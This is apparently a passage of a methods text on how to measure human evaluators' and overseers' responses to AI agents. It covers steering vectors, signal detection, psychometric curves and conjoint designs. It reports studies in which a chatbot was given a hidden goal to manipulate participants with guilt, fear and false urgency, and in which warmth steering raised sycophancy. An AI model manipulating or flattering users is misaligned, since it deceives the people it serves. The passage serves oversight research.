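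The trials involved 3,534 adults in the UK. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later. Both trials randomized the strength of the steering, whether the conversations were about emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot had access to summaries of earlier conversations.

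Over the month, people rated the warm versions (λ above zero) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. But ratings peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1. Perceived warmth had risen steadily in the calibration study, so the drop probably happened because people disliked the extra warmth, not because the vector stopped working at high strength. An experimenter who compared only −1 with 1 would have missed this peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the median one from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at 0.28, so the peak is not far from the behaviour of real products.

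The preference for warmth also faded. After the first session, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by session twenty the difference was only 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any stage.

A developer who asked people for their opinion after one conversation would therefore have overestimated how much they would prefer the warm chatbot a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from such brief interactions. But their participants each used and rated one chatbot, rather than choosing between two answers as raters do, so the 11 and the 4 don't estimate the bias in any company's training data.

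Other responses persisted as the ratings faded. People with warm chatbots were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their wellbeing was no better than that of people with cold chatbots. An experimenter who measured only enjoyment would have concluded that the effect of warmth was wearing off.

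### Checking a vector with human raters

Calibration can also reveal that people disagree about the trait itself. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users, language models that play the customer when developers test an AI agent. Real users are often curt and give up easily, but simulated ones tend to be as polite and thorough as assistants. The researchers therefore looked for a direction in the model's activations that would make it write more like a user. They had the model reflect on each of 720 dialogues from both the user's side and the assistant's, then subtracted the average activations for the assistant's side from those for the user's.

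Their version of the update scales the vector to the activations:

h′ = h + α‖h‖(v/‖v‖)

The bars stand for length, so an α of 0.1 moves the activations by a tenth of their length in the direction of v. Thirty people rated 200 requests that the model wrote at four steering strengths, with six people rating each request. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for user-like style rose from 2.23 without steering to 2.62, 3.29 and 3.77 as α increased to 0.3.

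This average covers three features of style, and people agreed about some more than others. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when raters' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.800 for brevity, 0.579 for how much information a request gave at once, and 0.432 for informality. Whether a message seems casual depends more on the reader than whether it seems short, so an experimenter who sets an agent's informality to a particular level can't assume that every evaluator experiences the same level.

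A language model also scored the requests. Its average informality score rose only from 1.02 to 1.50, while the human average rose from 2.18 to 3.32. If the researchers had relied on the model's scores alone, they would have concluded that steering hardly affected informality.

Stronger steering can make one behaviour more realistic and another less so. In simulated tutoring sessions, Jeong and colleagues compared the model's messages with those of real students who were struggling with mathematics. Real students misunderstood something in 21.5 percent of their messages, and steering raised the model's rate from 3.6 to 18.9 percent. But the same setting also raised the model's expressions of doubt from 39.4 to 57.2 percent, further from the real students' 33.7 percent. None of the strengths they tried matched the students on every behaviour.

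Safe strengths also vary between models. Granite 3.3 8B, one of the models tested, worked normally up to an α of 0.2, but got stuck repeating tokens in 13 percent of its outputs at 0.3 and in 91 percent at 0.4. Anyone who applies a strength from a published experiment to a new model has to recalibrate it.

### Instructions and delivered behaviour

Experimenters who use prompts have even more reason to measure what the agent did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a policy, an investment or a health supplement before and after learning more about it. About a third read a fixed set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side.

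The researchers used two versions of the system prompt. In one, they told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal without mentioning these techniques, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. To find out how the model had behaved in the policy conversations, they had another language model look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They checked the second model's judgments against 5,401 human annotations.

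At least one of the cues appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under the explicit prompt and 8.8 percent under the other prompt. If the two groups were labelled "manipulation" and "no manipulation", both labels would be inaccurate, because most replies from the agent told to manipulate contained no manipulative cue, and some replies from the other agent did.

These percentages don't measure how many people encountered manipulation. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If the cues were spread randomly over five replies, about 84 percent of people in the first group and 37 percent in the second would have seen at least one. The cues probably clustered in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. To find out how many people saw a cue, an experimenter has to count the conversations that contain one, as well as the replies.

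In the policy studies, both versions of the chatbot changed people's opinions more than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The count of cues rules out the possibility that the explicit prompt failed to make the model more manipulative, which leaves the explanation that the extra manipulation made no difference to people. In finance and health, the explicit prompt did have a larger effect on some outcomes, but Akbulut and colleagues didn't count cues there, so it is harder to say why.

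They also examined which cues correlated with changes of opinion. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, and disparaging other groups was associated with more. These correlations are weak evidence about cause because the cues were not randomly assigned. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting. The agent's behaviour in a live conversation depends partly on the participant, so the safest comparison is between randomly assigned groups of participants. The measured behaviour then helps to interpret the difference between them.

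### When one setting changes several things

Researchers also need to measure unintended changes in the agent's behaviour, because evaluators may be responding to those. Kirk and colleagues found that their vector also changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, their chatbot's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 to 88.6 percent. Their trials used a narrower range of λ, but warmth and sycophancy would still have increased together. People who preferred the moderately warm chatbot may therefore have liked its warmth, its sycophancy or both.

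This is a general problem with text, because features of language tend to occur together. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of angry reviews, which also contain more swearing. Similarly, experimenters who make an answer more assertive can inadvertently change its complexity too. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer) shows that random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because it balances the people in the two groups but not the other features of the texts.

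They distinguish between the feature that the researcher has measured, z, and all the other features that affect readers, b. The effect of interest is the difference that z makes for each possible b, averaged over how common each b is:

average effect = Σ Pr(b) × [average response(z = 1, b) − average response(z = 0, b)]

Suppose that z is confident wording, b is length, and raters would give these average scores out of 100:

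| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 60 | 70 |
| Confident | 68 | 72 |

Confident wording adds 8 points to a short answer and 2 to a long one. If both lengths are equally common, its average effect is 5 points. But if the model writes longer answers whenever it uses confident wording, the experimenter compares long confident answers with short hedged ones and finds a difference of 12 points. The experimenter then attributes the effect of length to confidence, an error Fong and Grimmer call aliasing.

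Even an experimenter who keeps length the same can go wrong by using only one text. A test with a short answer would give 8 points and a test with a long answer would give 2, and neither result would hold for answers in general. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 political science articles that used text in this way. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66 percent were open to aliasing and 97 percent used only one text per condition.

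Readers may also infer things the text doesn't state. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses experiments in which people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support an attack on it. Some versions describe the country as "a democracy" and others as "not a democracy". Readers of the democracy version are more likely to imagine a European country. If they are less willing to support an attack, the reason may be the country's supposed location rather than its system of government.

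Two versions are information equivalent if they leave people's beliefs about everything in the background the same:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Z is the version a person reads and B is what that person believes about the background. The condition has to hold for each person. Dafoe and colleagues expect it to fail often, because people have learned which things go together and use this to infer what they aren't told. Artificial participants do the same. *AI Behavioral Science* cites work by Gui and Toubia, who found that when a language model playing a customer is told that a product's price is high, it responds as if competitors' prices are high too.

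An evaluator who interacts with a confident agent may similarly assume that it is a newer model, or that someone has checked its work. A company that wants to know how confident wording affects its raters should count the influence of these assumptions as part of the effect, because its raters will make them too. But a researcher who wants to know whether people value confidence for its own sake has to rule them out.

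Experimenters can detect the problem with a placebo test, in which they ask people about something the setting should not have changed. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week whether their chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations. Among those whose chatbot had no such memory, the warm versions scored 13.2 points higher than the cold ones. People apparently took warmth as a sign of memory, so they may have been reacting partly to an ability the warm chatbot didn't have.

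### Keeping the other features the same

The most direct solution is a minimal edit, such as adding "probably" to one sentence and leaving the rest unchanged. Aliasing is then unlikely, although the reader may still draw conclusions from the added word. Minimal edits only work for text that the experimenter prepares in advance. They also suit some traits better than others, since changing one word can't make a chatbot warm.

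For broader traits, the experimenter can match the content instead. In *Mind the Style*, for example, the route was fixed, so both chatbots had to convey the same directions. An experimenter could also give a confident agent and a hesitant one the same list of facts and the same length limit. This controls the features on the list but not the others. The same happened when Dafoe and colleagues gave readers more detail about the imaginary country. The detail evened out beliefs about what it covered and about closely related things, but not about the rest.

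They tested two other remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. The best remedy was a story in which something close to chance had determined whether the country was a democracy, because readers then had less reason to connect democracy with anything else. In an experiment on evaluators, researchers might say that a coin toss had decided how confidently the agent would write. But the evaluators would then know what the experiment was about and might deliberately ignore the wording. Fong and Grimmer think such designs are often impossible with text.

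They recommend writing many versions of each text instead. If twenty confident answers and twenty hedged ones cover different subjects and lengths, an accidental feature of one answer can't determine the result. After the experiment, the researcher can also measure a feature that nobody had considered and adjust for it. However, more versions don't help if the same side effect appears in all of them. For example, twenty warm replies from Kirk and colleagues' chatbot would probably all be more sycophantic than their cold counterparts.

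Language models can produce these versions in large numbers. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes steering a model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers strengthen one feature to create a text that is nearly the same as the original. Because the feature may not appear in the text as strongly as intended, they measure its intensity in each finished text, and they control for other differences using a numerical summary of the whole text. Imai and Nakamura (*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) also propose using generative models to draw more valid conclusions about the effects of texts.

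Whichever method produced the behaviour, the experimenter needs a manipulation check done by people who are not evaluators in the main experiment. Asking evaluators how confident an agent sounds before they judge it draws their attention to its confidence. Asking them afterwards is little better, because someone who has just caught the agent in an error may remember it as less confident. The check should also cover features that are meant to stay the same, as the coherence ratings did in the calibration study of warmth. It should use many outputs from the agent, because a language model's replies vary and a single one may not be representative.

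Finally, according to *AI Behavioral Science*, companies can update the model behind an agent between tests, or withdraw it, as happened to Jones and Bergen with GPT-4.5. A manipulation check from March may therefore be a poor guide to the agent that evaluators meet in June. The paper recommends recording the exact model version, the dates and the full prompts, and repeating a fixed set of tests to detect drift. With an open model like Llama, researchers can keep their own copy, so evaluators meet the same agent that the researchers calibrated.

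## Turning judgments into measurements

Experimenters use a manipulation check to find out what the agent did. They need to measure the evaluator's response just as carefully, because a simple count of right and wrong answers can be misleading.

Suppose a company has a software agent that fills in expense records. To test the people who oversee it, an experimenter takes 200 correct records and overstates the amount in 40 of them by €5, €10, €20, €40 or €80, with eight records for each size of error. Two overseers, A and B, review all 200 records and flag the ones they think are wrong.

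| | Faulty records flagged (of 40) | Sound records flagged (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 28 | 16 |
| Overseer B | 34 | 64 |

B catches more faults, but A judges more records correctly, 172 (86 percent) compared with B's 130 (65 percent). Neither the number of faults caught nor the number of correct judgments is a good measure of skill. An overseer who flagged every record would catch all 40 faults, and one who flagged nothing would judge 160 records correctly, more than B did.

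### How large an error has to be

A psychometric function gives the probability of a response at each value of a parameter. It can answer the question of how large an error has to be before an overseer notices it. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, use this general form:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here x is the value of the parameter, in this case the size of the error, and ψ(x) is the probability of a flag. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The experimenter can choose among several such curves, and a convenient one for errors measured in euros is

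F(x) = 1/(1 + (α/x)^β)

The threshold, α, is the error size at which F reaches one half. The slope, β, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The guessing rate, γ, is the chance that the overseer flags a record with no error in it, which for A is 16 out of 160, or 0.10. The lapse rate, λ, is the chance of missing an error no matter how large it is, because the overseer looked away or pressed the wrong button.

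Say A caught two of the eight €5 errors, four of the €10 errors, six of the €20 errors and all of the larger ones. A curve with a threshold of €10, a slope of 2 and a lapse rate of 0.02 predicts that A will flag 28, 54, 80, 93 and 97 percent of the errors at the five sizes, close to the actual results. But with so few answers, many other curves would fit about as well. In simulations, Wichmann and Hill found that with some arrangements of levels, even 120 trials were too few to estimate the threshold and slope reliably, and A saw only 40 errors. Their paper *The psychometric function II* describes how to measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means simulating many new sets of answers from the fitted curve, refitting the curve to each set, and seeing how much the threshold and slope vary.

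Leaving out the lapse rate can badly distort the other estimates. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who does six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task. On the last trial, with the most visible stimulus, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, so the score for that block drops from 100 to 98 percent. If the lapse rate is fixed at zero, this one miss cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that must reach 100 percent gives a miss at the easiest level almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate it. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the slope hardly changes (1.062).

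Collecting more data makes the mistake worse, because the bias stays the same size while the margin of error shrinks around the wrong answer. Wichmann and Hill recommend letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.06, and suggest that an observer with a higher rate needs encouragement or possibly replacement. Their advice is sensible in a vision laboratory, but overseers' lapses are part of what an experimenter wants to measure, so replacing inattentive overseers would make the group look better than it is.

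Lapses also depend on incentives. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) assumes that acquiring information takes effort. In its analysis, as incentives rise, the lower lapse rate (errors at the low end of the scale) falls from 0.208 to 0.009 and the slope becomes steeper, while the threshold stays at about 0.5. An experimenter who pays a large bonus for every fault found may therefore greatly overestimate how attentive the company's overseers really are.

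Some misses on easy items only look like lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that they can also happen because the observer isn't sensitive enough or the range of levels is too narrow. If an expense claim runs to thousands of euros, even an €80 error may be hard to see, so the experimenter should include larger errors before concluding that anyone lapsed. Apparent lapses can also occur when one answer affects the next. An overseer who has just flagged three records may hesitate to flag a fourth, and *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* describes how such habits can mimic inattention.

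The function assumes that answers are independent and that the overseer doesn't learn or tire during the test. If either assumption is false, the answers usually scatter further from the curve than chance would explain, so Wichmann and Hill recommend checking the fit against simulated data. The function also assumes that the response only rises or only falls along the scale, which is reasonable for the size of an error but not for every behaviour parameter. An S-shaped curve would have hidden the U-shaped response of people with a cooperative partner in the gaze experiments, and the peak in ratings at a moderate setting in the warmth experiment.

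### Telling faulty records from sound ones

Signal detection theory addresses the problem that B may catch more faults just by flagging more records. It assumes that each record looks wrong to the overseer to some degree, and that the overseer flags every record that looks wrong enough to pass a cut-off. Faulty records look more wrong on average, but some sound records look more wrong than some faulty ones, so any cut-off will miss some faults or flag some sound records, and usually both.

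The theory uses two numbers from the test. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty records that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound records flagged. (This F has nothing to do with the curve F(x).) From these it calculates sensitivity and the response criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that faulty and sound records make. It is zero for someone who flags both at the same rate. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the overseer needs more evidence before flagging a record.

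Overseer A has a hit rate of 28/40, or 0.70, and a false-alarm rate of 16/160, or 0.10. The corresponding z-scores are 0.52 and −1.28, so d′ is about 1.81 and c about 0.38. Overseer B's rates are 0.85 and 0.40, which give a d′ of about 1.29 and a c of about −0.39. B is worse at telling faulty records from sound ones, but catches more faults because B flags records more readily.

*Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), which tests when language models choose to act, matches d′ to the slope of the psychometric function and c to the point where the curve crosses from mostly "no" to mostly "yes". If a change to the agent moves an overseer's curve sideways, the overseer has become more or less willing to flag cases, while a flatter curve suggests that the overseer has become worse at telling cases apart.

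Researchers have started to apply signal detection to AI oversight. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a detection task, and separates whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person notices them. We can't tell from a low d′ alone whether the cues were inaccessible or the person missed them. If the company's software hides the receipts, A and B will both score badly however carefully they read.

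### Why the test needs sound records

A test that contains only faulty records favors evaluators who are quick to suspect a fault. Without the 160 fault-free records, the experimenter would know only that B caught 85 percent of faults and A 70 percent, and would promote B.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used language models instead of people as the overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with a description of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work, and the researchers varied how detailed this description was. Evidence of the error was always visible, and overall hit rates were between 99.3 and 100 percent at every level of detail. But in the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 percent as the descriptions became more thorough. Judged only on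 the faulty items, this model would have seemed an excellent overseer, even though it rejected nearly everything when the descriptions were most thorough.

Including sound records also lets us estimate how often an overseer's flags would be correct in practice. One record in five was faulty in the test, but real faults are often much rarer. Suppose one in 1,000 is faulty, and the overseers keep the same hit and false-alarm rates. Out of 100,000 records, 100 are faulty. A flags 70 of these along with 9,990 sound ones, so about 0.7 percent of A's flags are correct. B flags 85 along with 39,960 sound ones, so about 0.2 percent are correct. B catches 15 more faults than A but raises 29,970 more false alarms, or about 2,000 for each extra catch. That may be acceptable if a missed fault could bankrupt the company, so we can't tell from d′ alone which overseer is better for a given job.

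The overseers probably won't keep the same rates, though, because people tend to flag less when faults are rare. The calculation shows the effect of a change in fault frequency alone.

If B had caught all 40 faults, d′ would be infinite, because z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI assistants, avoids this by adding half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, and makes the same correction for false alarms. B's hit rate would then be 40.5/41, or about 0.988. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses d′ to measure how well people recognize AI teammates, leaves "not sure" answers out of the calculation. This is simple, but if people say "not sure" mostly when the case is hard, the remaining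 answers make them seem better judges than they are.

These measurements depend on knowing which records are faulty. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so estimating how many a red-teamer has not yet found requires other methods.

### Is A really the better judge?

The comparison between A and B is weaker than the calculation suggests, partly because of chance. The uncertainty in a hit rate is roughly

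margin = 1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n)

where n is the number of faulty records. For A this is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 14 percentage points either way, so A's long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 84 percent. Having 200 records doesn't help, because only the 40 faulty ones can produce hits.

The same reasoning applies to d′. If the two overseers' judgments are treated as independent, the difference of 0.52 in d′ has a margin of about 0.71, so chance could explain it. The difference in c, 0.77, has a margin of only about 0.35. The test therefore gives good evidence that B flags more readily, but only weak evidence that B discriminates worse. The experimenter would need around 800 records, 160 of them faulty, to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference in d′ of this size.

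The other reason for doubt is that d′ assumes impressions of faulty and sound records are equally spread out. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this by having 31 professional airport screeners inspect the same kind of simulated images under normal instructions and under instructions to flag bags more readily. The screeners' ability should not have changed, but d′ fell when they flagged more. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary in how hard they are to see, so bags containing them produce a wider range of impressions than harmless bags. The same problem may well arise with overseers, since planted faults also range from obvious to subtle.

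Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure alongside d′:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread of impressions for sound items divided by the spread for faulty ones. If s is 1, d_a equals d′. The researchers estimated s at 0.5 from a second experiment in which 124 screeners rated their confidence. With that value, A and B no longer differ, and both score about 1.47.

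The two assumptions lead to different predictions about how many faults A would catch if it flagged 40 percent of sound records, as B does. A would catch 94 percent of the faults if the spreads are equal, but 85 percent, the same as B, if s is 0.5.

Using the psychometric function requires another assumption, that flags on records without faults are guesses unrelated to the evidence. If B flags 40 percent of all records whether or not anything looks wrong, B must have noticed 75 percent of the faults to reach a hit rate of 85 percent (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40). By the same calculation, A noticed only 67 percent. So B is the better judge under this assumption, but A is better under another, and they tie under a third.

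Each overseer has given only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, so reviewing more sound and faulty records would not settle the question. The experimenter needs to see how the two rates change together. To do this, the experimenter can ask overseers to review some records strictly and others leniently, or change the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. It is easier to ask overseers how confident they are. A five-point scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty" has four possible cut-offs, and each gives its own pair of rates. But this relies on confidence reflecting the same impression that the overseer uses to decide.

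### Varying several features at once

So far, only the error has differed between records. But the company might also want to know whether its overseers respond to the agent's confident tone, the length of its notes, or a claim that it has double-checked the amount. A single experiment can test all three if the experimenter randomizes each one independently for every record. Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment, a method they adopted from marketing. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto used one to study which presidential candidates people prefer, varying eight features of the candidates, such as religion, income and military service.

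The method answers the question of how much each feature matters on average, a quantity that Hainmueller and colleagues call the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the same kind of weighted average as Fong and Grimmer's, taken over the combinations of the other features. Because the experimenter has randomized those features too, they are balanced between confident and hedged records, and the estimate is a simple subtraction:

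AMCE of tone = (average response to confident records) − (average response to hedged records)

Every record counts towards the estimate for every feature, so adding a feature doesn't require more records. The experimenter also doesn't have to test every combination of features. The candidate experiment had 186,624 possible candidates, and its 311 respondents saw at most 3,732 of them.

In the expense example, suppose half of the faulty records and half of the sound ones had confident notes, and the rest had hedged notes. A caught 12 of the 20 confident faults and 16 of the 20 hedged ones, so a confident tone lowered A's hit rate by 20 percentage points. A also flagged 4 of the 80 confident sound records and 12 of the 80 hedged ones. This gives a d′ of 1.90 for confident records and 1.88 for hedged ones, with c at 0.70 and 0.10 respectively. A could tell faulty records from sound ones about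 equally well in both cases, so the hit rate fell because A needed more evidence to challenge a confident agent, not because confidence hid the errors.

The company could respond to such a result by telling overseers to be stricter with confident notes, whereas a drop in sensitivity would call for better evidence or training. (With only 20 faults of each kind, the 20-point effect has a margin of about 28 points, so a real experiment would have to be several times larger.)

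The simple subtraction depends on several assumptions. Hainmueller and colleagues assume that earlier items don't affect later answers. This would be wrong if A caught a bad error in a confident record and then distrusted confident notes for the rest of the day. They suggest comparing people's answers on the first task with their answers on later ones, and using only the first if carryover seems likely. For side-by-side comparisons, they also assume that it doesn't matter which item comes first.

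The subtraction can also go wrong if the experimenter rules out some combinations. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists with no college education as too unrealistic. The effect of education then has to be averaged only over professions that could appear at both education levels being compared. Otherwise only the college-educated group includes scientists, and the effect of profession gets mixed up with that of education.

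Even a correct average applies only to a particular mix of features. In the earlier table of scores for confident and hedged answers, the average effect is 5 points if short and long answers are equally common, but 2.6 points if nine answers in ten are long. To predict the effect at a company, an experimenter should therefore weight each combination of features by how often the company's agent produces it.

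An average can hide disagreement between people. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026) notes that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so its sign can be the opposite of what the majority prefers. If 60 percent of raters score confident answers 2 points lower and the other 40 percent score them 10 points higher, the average effect is +2.8, although most raters dislike confidence. A reward model trained on scores could then rate confident answers higher, as the minority does.

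*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adapts the AMCE to the pairwise choices that developers use to train reward models. The adapted measure compares an answer that has a feature to one that lacks it, keeping the other features equal. The paper shows that existing preference data can be enough to identify the feature's effect, but only if certain conditions hold, including enough overlap between the features. An experimenter who randomizes the features can create that overlap.

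### Differences between judges and between items

A and B are two people, and the 40 faults are 40 of the countless mistakes an agent could make. A multilevel model estimates how much of the variation in responses comes from differences between judges and how much from differences between items. A simple version is

z(probability that judge j flags item i) = b₀ + b₁ × fault_i + u_j + w_i

The variable fault_i is 1 for a faulty record and 0 for a sound one. The term u_j is how much more readily judge j flags records than the average judge does, and w_i is how much more suspicious record i looks than other records of its kind. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. Without u and w, the formula is the signal detection model again, with b₁ as d′. The experimenter can also let b₁ differ between judges, since they differ in skill as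 well as in caution.

Researchers often include judges in such a model but forget the items. Wolsiefer explains that results then generalize to new people only if those people see exactly the same items. Suppose the effect of confident wording varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and between items with a standard deviation of 20. Leaving aside the noise in single answers, the standard error of the average effect is

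√(10²/number of judges + 20²/number of items)

With 100 judges and 10 items, the standard error is 6.4 points. Recruiting 1,000 judges would lower it only to 6.3, but using 40 items with the original 100 judges would lower it to 3.3. Ignoring the variation between items would give a standard error of about 1 point, and a result that depended on which ten items were chosen could be mistaken for a finding about confidence.

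A multilevel model also gives better estimates for individuals. Suppose the company tests many overseers, and their true hit rates average 75 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points. A's observed rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of A's shortfall is probably bad luck. The model combines A's observed rate with the group's distribution and estimates A's true hit rate at about 72 percent. The fewer faults A had seen, the closer the estimate would be to the group average.

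This works only if the judges and items are reasonable samples of those the experimenter cares about. Two overseers provide almost no information about how much overseers vary. The normal distribution can also describe overseers badly. If most read carefully and a few approve everything without looking, the model will pull its estimates for the careless ones towards the average, which makes them harder to spot. And if the company gave its hardest records to its best people, the model may have trouble separating the judges' skill from the records' difficulty, so the experimenter should assign records at random.

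When the agent responds live, the randomness in its replies is another source of variation. Peh and colleagues point out that a person who meets the agent once per item sees only one sample of its behaviour for each item, so this variation mixes with the noise in the person's own answers. Researchers can measure the agent's variation separately by giving it the same input many times.

### How reliability grows with more items

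If the company wants to rank its overseers or decide who needs training, it needs to know how much the scores would change with a different set of faults. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. In the example, the true hit rates have a variance of 8², or 64. Chance adds a variance of about 52 for someone like A, so the reliability is 64/(64 + 52), or about 0.55, which means that almost half of the variation in scores is luck.

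The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

ρ_k = kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of the original test. Doubling the number of faults from 40 to 80 raises reliability from 0.55 to 0.71, and doubling it again raises reliability to 0.83. The gains get smaller because there is less random error left to average out. For a reliability of 0.80, k has to be about 3.3, which means around 131 faults per overseer. Airports that test screeners with planted threats also need many threats per screener to get reliable scores.

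The formula assumes that the added items are as difficult as the old ones, measure the same skill, and have independent errors. If the extra faults are all copies of one mistake, an overseer who misses one will probably miss the rest, and the longer test is hardly more reliable than the short one. Peh and colleagues recommend treating several questions about one case as a single unit. They also note that performance depends heavily on which tasks people get, so a dependable score requires many different tasks. If overseers get tired, a longer test may measure something other than the original skill.

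A highly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Overseers who flag readily tend to be consistent about it, so a test that counted only hits could rank them very reliably by how suspicious they are.

### Which design suits which question

An experimenter can show each person every setting of the agent (a within-person design) or only one (a between-person design). In the expense example, confident and hedged notes can alternate in one sitting, so each person's responses to the two can be compared directly. This removes much of the noise that arises because people differ in how readily they flag things. If their flagging rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these differences alone add a standard error of 3 points to a comparison between two separate groups of 50 people. Within-person designs suit small features that vary from item to item.

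Having the same person evaluate several versions of an agent works badly for features that change how people see the agent as a whole. An overseer who has spent an hour with a careless agent will be prejudiced when they start on a careful one, and a person can't forget a month with a warm chatbot before trying a cold one. Studying these features requires a separate group for each version, and so more people.

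The experimenter also has to choose the values of the parameter. With fixed levels, everyone sees the same error sizes, which makes people easy to compare and shows the whole shape of the curve. In an adaptive design, the next level depends on the person's previous answers. If A catches a €20 error, the next one might be €15, and if A misses that, €18. Finding a threshold this way takes fewer trials because it avoids errors that A would almost certainly catch or miss.

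But the best levels depend on what the experimenter wants to estimate. *ALINE* (2025) describes a program that learns to choose them. To estimate the threshold and slope, it mostly chose levels near the threshold. To estimate the guessing and lapse rates, it chose very easy levels, where a mistake is more likely to be random than a failure to see the difference. An adaptive test designed to find A's threshold would therefore reveal little about how often A stops paying attention.

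Inattention can also distort the adaptive procedure, because a careless miss is treated as if the error had been too small to notice. *Psychophysics with children* found that lapses biased the thresholds from two common adaptive methods, and that fitting a whole psychometric function to the answers afterwards reduced the bias. Another drawback of adaptive levels is that each evaluator sees a different agent. Someone who catches more faults gets subtler ones, and may think the agent has improved.

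Showing that a mistake is rare requires a different calculation. If an overseer catches all of n planted faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Peh and colleagues use this rule to decide how many times to check that an AI system can't pass a test question on its own, but it also applies to people. An overseer who catches 10 faults out of 10 may still miss up to 26 percent in the long run. Showing that the miss rate is below 10 percent takes 29 faults without a miss, and showing that it is below 5 percent takes 59.

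It is often hard to choose a sample size in advance, because nobody knows how large the effects will be. Researchers may then be tempted to look at the results every day and stop when they become significant, but each look is another chance for a false positive. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, offer a way to do this legitimately. They calculate a running measure of the evidence, E, for which the following holds if the feature has no effect:

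Pr(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 0.05, the researcher can stop as soon as E reaches 20, and the risk of a false positive stays at about 5 percent however often anyone checks the results. The guarantee is approximate and improves as data accumulate. In the settings that Molitor and colleagues examined, experiments often had a better than even chance of stopping early, and the average reduction in sample size was often more than a quarter. They also describe stopping when an estimate is precise enough, whether or not it differs from zero. This suits a company hoping to show that its agent's tone makes no difference, because an experiment that stops only for significant effects could run to its limit without answering that question.

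## People who train an agent by reward and punishment

Conjoint experiments rely on the assumption that earlier items don't affect later answers. This is rarely true when people train an agent, because they adjust their feedback as they see the agent change.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues demonstrated this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They hired people online to teach the dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing" at zero, to praise and treats.

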